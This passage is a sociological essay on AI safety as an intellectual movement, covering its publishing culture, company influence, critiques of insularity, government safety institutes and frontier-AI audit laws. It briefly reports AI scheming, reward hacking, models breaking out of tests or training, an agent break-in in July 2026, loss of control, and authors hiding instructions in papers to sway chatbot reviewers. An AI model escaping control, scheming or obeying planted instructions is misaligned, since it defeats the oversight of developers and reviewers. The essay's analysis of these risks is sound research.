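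The lack of a leading journal matters less than it would in sociology because machine-learning researchers have largely given up journals for preprints, which they post online before peer review. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. AI safety researchers also publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where replies are quick and often detailed.

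To join the Alignment Forum, an applicant has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. The forum's moderators mainly screen authors instead of judging each paper as peer reviewers do, and members can publish quickly once they are admitted.

### Critics on the payroll

By Frickel and Gross's definition, a movement meets resistance from others in its field. Much safety research inside AI companies meets hardly any, because managers pay for it and customers like models that follow instructions. Resistance starts when a researcher wants to delay a product or publish something that embarrasses the company. A researcher may therefore do uncontroversial science most of the year and act as a member of a movement only on those occasions.

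Companies used to give researchers more freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. From about 2022, as companies began selling their models, they restricted what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and people avoided projects they thought the reviewers would block. A former researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

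This is anonymous testimony about one company, so it can't show how common the problem is. Counting published or blocked papers wouldn't show it either, because researchers who expect a refusal may never start the project.

Transformer also accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", a broader charge than the one Ren and colleagues made about benchmarks. It says leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own safety research as a reason to let them build it first. Unlike tobacco companies, which denied the risks of smoking, AI companies advertise the risks of AI. But a company that sincerely believed its warnings might say the same things, so what it gives up when safety and sales conflict is better evidence of its sincerity than what it says.

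The founders of genetic toxicology were in a safer position. Those in universities had tenure, and those at Oak Ridge criticised chemicals, while their employer's business was nuclear energy. A safety researcher at OpenAI who warns about language models is more like a chemist at a pesticide company who warns about pesticides. AI safety researchers do have some protection, because their skills are scarce and another company or a non-profit may hire them. But those who own shares in their company may lose money if their warnings succeed.

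Critics who work inside a company can examine unreleased systems and object before a decision is final, whereas outsiders often learn of a danger only after the release. The AI safety movement would lose much of its influence if every member who disagreed with an employer resigned.

Non-profits are more independent, but people move between them and the companies. METR, which tests leading models for dangerous abilities, was founded by a former company researcher and has hired several others. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Transformer's sources said that people generally handled such connections in good faith. Transformer also has a connection, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is the largest donor to the field Transformer was criticising.

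### Extending the theory beyond the academy

In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel listed several scholars who had extended the theory, including Mikaila Arthur. Frickel and Gross had emphasised eminent insiders, but in 2009 Arthur gave outside social movements a larger role in changing universities. Using women's studies and Asian American studies as cases, she argued that political and intellectual outsiders create many new disciplines.

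Arthur's version would explain AI safety's founding better than the grievance proposition does. Transhumanism, and later effective altruism, would supply members and ideas, as the women's movement did in her cases. But the activists she studied wanted universities to create courses and posts, while AI safety's founders built much of what they needed outside them. Artificial intelligence, the field they criticised, had itself sought a place in universities, and *New academic fields as social movements* (2005) applies a similar theory to it, along with agricultural chemistry, molecular biology and radio astronomy. Arthur's theory can therefore help explain who founded AI safety, but it helps less in explaining why AI safety did not become a discipline.

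Tom Waidzunas's *Intellectual Opportunity Structures and Science-Targeted Activism* (2013) examines the American "ex-gay" movement, which claims that people can change their sexual orientation and wanted to change science from outside. From 1973, the main mental health organisations increasingly shut the movement out through their policies. Psychologists later formally recognised religious diversity, and the American Psychological Association then adopted some of the movement's ideas but still maintained that therapy cannot alter sexual orientation.

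Waidzunas adds that a profession's rules and values, as well as its jobs and money, can create an opening for a movement. The profession may accept only part of the movement's message. Machine-learning researchers, for example, accepted concerns about reward hacking more readily than the claim that a superintelligence might take control.

John Parker and Edward Hackett's 2012 article in the *American Sociological Review* examined emotion in the Resilience Alliance, a close group of environmental scientists. *Island Time, the Resilience Alliance and Scientific Change*, a 2012 blog post, calls the article a detailed social history of how a small network grew into the alliance. Parker and Hackett argued that short, intense meetings in isolated places built trust and excitement, which helped members produce creative work. The same bonds made members less likely to doubt one another's ideas, and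 growth threatened the closeness that had made the early work possible.

This fits AI safety's retreats, shared offices and shared houses. It also suggests that the field can't easily keep the benefits of closeness without the groupthink, because both come from the same friendships. Outside critics would have to supply some of the doubt.

Frickel extended the theory with "shadow mobilization", his term for how experts organise inside social movements, often unnoticed. *The Organization of Expert Activism* (Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson, 2015) compares experts in Louisiana's environmental justice movement with those in Washington State's alternative agriculture movement. It concludes that these experts' networks are a strategic response to accumulating risks. *Embodied, embedded or both*, a later study by Frickel, Porcelli and colleagues, examines how far experts' training and employment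 predict which of two movements in Greater Boston they join.

For AI safety, this would draw attention to people whom headcounts miss, such as an engineer who quietly advises a protest group or a legislator's staff. The anonymous signatures on the July 2026 employees' letter show that some support is hidden. The main difference is that most active members of AI safety are experts themselves, and they have had no large lay movement to work within. The idea will fit better if protest groups such as PauseAI grow. Researchers could then repeat the Boston study and ask whether working at an AI company makes someone more likely to join safety research, AI ethics or a protest.

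### Movement, epistemic community or profession

Ahmed and colleagues prefer to call AI safety an epistemic community. Peter Haas popularised the term in political science in 1992 with *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. He used it for networks of professionals with recognised expertise, whom governments consult when they are uncertain. The term fits the scientists who work on Bengio's international report quite well, but it fits poorly for the Singularity Institute in 2000, which had no recognised expertise and which no government consulted. It also leaves out the resistance from computer scientists, which helps explain why the movement built its own institutions.

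Others might see AI safety as a profession that serves an industry. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations compete for control over particular kinds of work. Employees who test models before release increasingly look like such an occupation. Companies would need these testers even if none of the testers feared extinction, just as chemical companies needed mutagenicity tests after 1976. But AI safety has no required qualification, licence or professional body that could discipline its members, so employers largely decide who counts as a safety researcher.

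If companies cut their safety budgets, the response would help show whether AI safety is better described as a profession, a movement or an epistemic community. Members of a profession would mostly look for similar work elsewhere. Members of a movement would protest and try to continue the research with other money, and an epistemic community would probably take its case to governments. Different parts of AI safety might respond in each of these ways.

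The idea of a movement still best explains how the field arose and why machine-learning researchers resisted it, but the idea of a profession better explains the jobs many newcomers now take. If those jobs multiply while the complaint about the direction of AI fades, AI safety will have become an industry profession, even if its members keep the old vocabulary.

### The argument over insularity

Many AI safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and some mostly work, live and socialise with one another. The publication Transformer argues that this lets a few ideas dominate. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers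 in language technology complained that newcomers ignored the main academic conferences and kept reinventing existing methods.

In 2025 a group of researchers made another criticism, this time of research on "scheming", the secret pursuit by an AI system of its own goals. They compared it to the ape language studies of fifty years earlier, in which researchers had seen more language in their animals than was there. They warned that people who already fear rogue AI may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, especially when a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. They took the risk seriously and wanted stricter methods. Companies may have the opposite bias, since they have a financial reason to treat the same behaviour as harmless.

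Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying for a movement, because it most needs to persuade people its members don't work with.

Defenders of the present arrangement mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Hilton pointed out that someone who expects AGI within two years may think there is no time to write papers. Hiring people one already knows also saves work, as the independent researcher Alex Altair found when vetting applicants for his team.

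Peer review in computer science is also a weak alternative. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. ICML, a major conference, condemned this and forbade authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots. Forum posts are free to read, and critics can answer them the same day.

These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but they do not justify avoiding outside critics, since a researcher can post a preprint and send it to a sceptic the same day. The appeal to urgency is also partly circular, because people who believe that AGI is two years away have a reason to skip the scrutiny that might show them they are wrong.

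Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes shared standards in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He argues that ordinary machine-learning research shows what a system can do on average, but safety research must show that it won't do certain things even in the worst case. A score of 99.9 percent may be excellent for a translation system but useless for safety if the remaining 0.1 percent includes a catastrophe.

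His code has eight principles, including independent verification and an explicit account of uncertainty. It also has four levels of disclosure, so researchers can withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details without keeping everything secret. The code would make the evidence for a safety claim easier for others to check, but it would not certify any AI system as safe.

Navaie tested part of his case on ten alignment papers, which he coded himself.

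| Practice | Papers out of ten | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Is transparent about methods and materials | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie considers the lack of independent verification the most important result. But a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, so many fields would score close to zero on that part of the test. Outsiders can audit a paper before publication, so the lack of such audits is more telling. The pilot also included no ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show that alignment research is worse. He plans a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

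In a separate audit of eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This suggests that people can apply his scoring system consistently, but not that high-scoring papers are more often right.

A laboratory that adopted the code alone would have to publish its failures and wait for outside checks, so it would look worse and move more slowly than its competitors. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem. Funders could make the standards a condition of their grants, and Coefficient Giving is large enough to do so almost by itself. But that would give one donor still more power over how the field works, and it would not bind researchers on company salaries, whose papers already need approval from the company's lawyers.

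## Government institutes and audit laws as a path to permanence

Since 2023, governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, paid for research on controlling it, and begun to pass laws that require AI companies to assess catastrophic risks. AI safety could therefore outlast its current donors. But governments have already changed the institutes' names and responsibilities, and the laws mainly create work for people who test models and check compliance.

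### How a movement ends

Frickel and Gross expected every SIM either to disappear or to become an institution. A movement can become an institution to varying degrees. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* quotes Frickel and Gross asking how a movement acquires "some level of institutional stability".

University departments tend to keep a movement's work tied to its aim, because members train students and help choose their successors. Government support can only partly substitute for them, because the work could become permanent while the movement lost control of its purpose. Ministers decide what an official institute is for, even if it pays researchers for years. An audit law can create demand for audits that survives a change of minister, but legislators decide what counts as compliance.

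### The institutes and their money

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one of the same name that month. Both were meant to test advanced models, before release if possible. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the government's science department. It also studies ways to reduce the risks it finds, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

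Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year, after an award of £240 million in 2025. The American centre gets $10 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed 35 times that amount to AI safety in August 2026 alone. In October 2026, the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

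Some government money also goes to outside researchers. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund initially worth £15 million for alignment research. In 2023 the American NSF announced $10.9 million for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. Both programmes had private partners. The British fund's included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, and the NSF's were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

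Members of the movement have also obtained senior government posts. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung would be Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She had previously worked on AI governance at FHI and OpenAI.

The American centre has been much less stable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación in November 2026, describes a "tiny" division without a permanent leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then it had its third name in three years,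 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's laboratory. The government also expected public confidence in AI to help the economy grow. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

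eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the new remit a significant departure from that of 2023, which had included social harms. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. But bias was mainly the concern of AI ethics, so AI safety lost little when the government dropped it.

The government's examples matter more because they all involve people using AI to do harm, whereas the founders of AI safety worried mostly about a system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can correct. A government can take up misuse more easily, because its police and intelligence agencies already deal with criminals and foreign attackers. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.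 AI Now studies the social effects of technology and does not share AI safety's main fear, but it too expected the new partners to influence the UK institute's work.

The security ministries' aims do not seem to have replaced the original one, which would have been goal displacement. The Alignment Project is good evidence of this, since the institute launched it five months after the change of name. The government instead added aims that it valued more and gave them more money. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* breaks down the October 2026 package into £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyber-defence and £120 million for the institute, which itself tests for biological and cyber risks. Officials were responding to months of incidents in which AI models had broken out of tests or training, but most of the money was for defence against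 familiar threats.

The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the centre in June 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, became the industry's main contact in government for testing and research (NIST, 2025).

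Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao has the better case. MacKenzie is right that the testing survived, but the institute now also argues against foreign safety rules, an aim that many in the movement would oppose.

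The word "demonstrable" may have mattered more than the name. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and testers can measure whether a model helps with any of them. In 2025 nobody could demonstrate that an AI system would escape human control, and AI safety's founders had wanted people to prepare before anyone could demonstrate it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made part of that danger demonstrable, so officials could now include that part without changing the wording.

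As with mutation tests and cancer, the methods transfer easily between the two aims. A researcher who can measure whether a model can hack a bank can work for someone worried about criminals or about the model itself. The institutes could therefore keep the movement's researchers busy for years while having them work on fewer of the movement's questions.

### Laws that make companies pay

Genetic toxicology got a dependable market from the Toxic Substances Control Act, and several governments have begun to create something similar for AI.

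The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand information, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

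A code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance lists loss of control as one of four risks they must consider. Under the code, outside evaluators should also test the models, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched early and still cannot find qualified evaluators. The movement's training programmes could therefore make this exception harder to use by supplying more qualified evaluators.

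Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. The requirement covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and that build frontier models, the largest and most capable systems (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

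These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it every year. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using a model internally before release, among other things. Internal use matters to AI safety because a company could lose control of a model it has never released. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois closely follows the definitions in California's SB 53, which counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. As written, the state laws keep more of the movement's original concern than the American centre's remit does.

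The audits are narrower. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. A company that promises little could therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot, unless auditors interpret "material gaps" strictly. The company also hires the auditor, who may be lenient to avoid losing a client. Public summaries should discourage the worst leniency, since outsiders can compare them.

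SB 315 also partly turns existing practice into law. As Crowell & Moring points out in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers can meet some of the reporting duties through the system cards, or technical summaries, that they may already publish with new models. According to Cooley (2026), large developers will also pay fees that help fund the regime, which gives regulators a source of money other than donors.

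Demand for audits could start before 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, and chemical companies likewise adopted mutation tests before Congress passed the 1976 law. The market may still be small. If ten companies met SB 315's revenue threshold and each audit needed 20 people full-time, there would be 200 jobs, fewer than one for every ten fellows that training programmes expected to produce in 2026. The 1976 law covered a stream of new chemicals from an entire industry, whereas SB 315 requires one audit a year from each of a few companies.

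California legislators have considered a bill, AB 1405, that would create a public register of AI auditors. A register could help clients find qualified auditors and give the public somewhere to report bad ones, which would be a step towards making AI auditing a profession. But a register does not oblige anyone to buy an audit, and Cooley points out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires one. The register's effect on demand for audits would depend on other laws.

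| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Safety work it calls for | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, including for loss of control | Research on control methods that don't yet exist |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Risk frameworks and compliance audits | An outside standard for how good a framework must be |
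| FRONTIER Act (US) | Introduced in July 2026 | Risk plans, incident reports and independent verification | Any effect until Congress passes it |
| American AI Security Act (US) | Introduced in November 2026 | Government tests for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers | Loss of control as a subject of its own |

None of these measures requires companies to fund research on controlling systems more capable than their overseers. An auditor can check whether a company used the best available method, but somebody else has to invent a better one. This is a serious limit for the AI safety movement, whose members think existing methods may not be good enough. Congress could require toxicology tests because Ames and others had already invented them. An AI law could still help indirectly, since a company that fails an audit has a reason to pay for better methods.

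### Reversals, promises and access

The American arrangements are easy to undo because no statute protects the federal centre. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But as of mid-September, none of the AI bills the committee had cleared had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

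The White House, meanwhile, was taking closer control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more prominence and money would not make the centre more independent.

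Congress could also override the state laws. According to Saxena, the package that includes the FRONTIER Act would, for three years, block state rules on how companies build AI models, and Congress could renew the ban. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the package's sponsors, confirmed that the ban would cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's audits might then never begin. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with national duties, including review by independent verification organisations, which could create a larger market for such reviews than any one state could. The danger for AI safety is that the ban might pass without these national duties, because the sponsors split the package into eleven bills.

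In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. No court can enforce it. The accord could still create some work for auditors, and a company may suffer for publicly breaking a promise. But researchers have little reason to build a career around a duty that a company can abandon when money is short, and an auditor who displeases the company has no law to rely on.

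Government access to models is mostly voluntary too. British law does not require companies to give the AI Security Institute their unreleased models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to plan a framework under which developers could offer models to the government for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make these government reviews mandatory, but a company could release its model if the government missed the review deadline.

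An institute that needs a company's permission to test a model may hesitate to embarrass that company. The British government is also accepting up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for its biosecurity work, compared with £120 million in new money for its institute. The credits are not cash, and officials would have to use some company's models anyway, but the government now relies on these companies for more than permission to test their models.

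### What the theory would predict

Each of these paths should lead to a different outcome. The predictions draw on Frickel and Gross's propositions and on what happened to genetic toxicology.

If the European and Illinois duties last and spread, the movement should wind down much as genetic toxicology did after 1976. There would be more evaluators and auditors, and many would take the work for the salary without having read Bostrom or Russell. Employers would recruit them through ordinary job advertisements, and personal ties would matter less than they did for earlier members. The field would look successful by Frickel and Gross's standard, but it could lose its aim if regulators stopped asking about loss of control once the easier tests became routine.

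State institutes could preserve more of the original programme if their researchers have some autonomy from ministers. The British institute has funding for several years and supports alignment research outside government, so it should still be doing so in 2030. The American centre probably won't be supporting such research then unless Congress establishes it in law and gives it a much larger budget. If the two ended up supporting alignment research to a similar extent, autonomy would matter less than the theory predicts.

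If only voluntary promises remain, AI safety will probably continue as a movement, with its complaint unresolved and its jobs dependent on donors and company managers. It could last a long time that way, but losing a large donor or going several years without an alarming incident could weaken it. Frickel and Gross would not consider it institutionalized.
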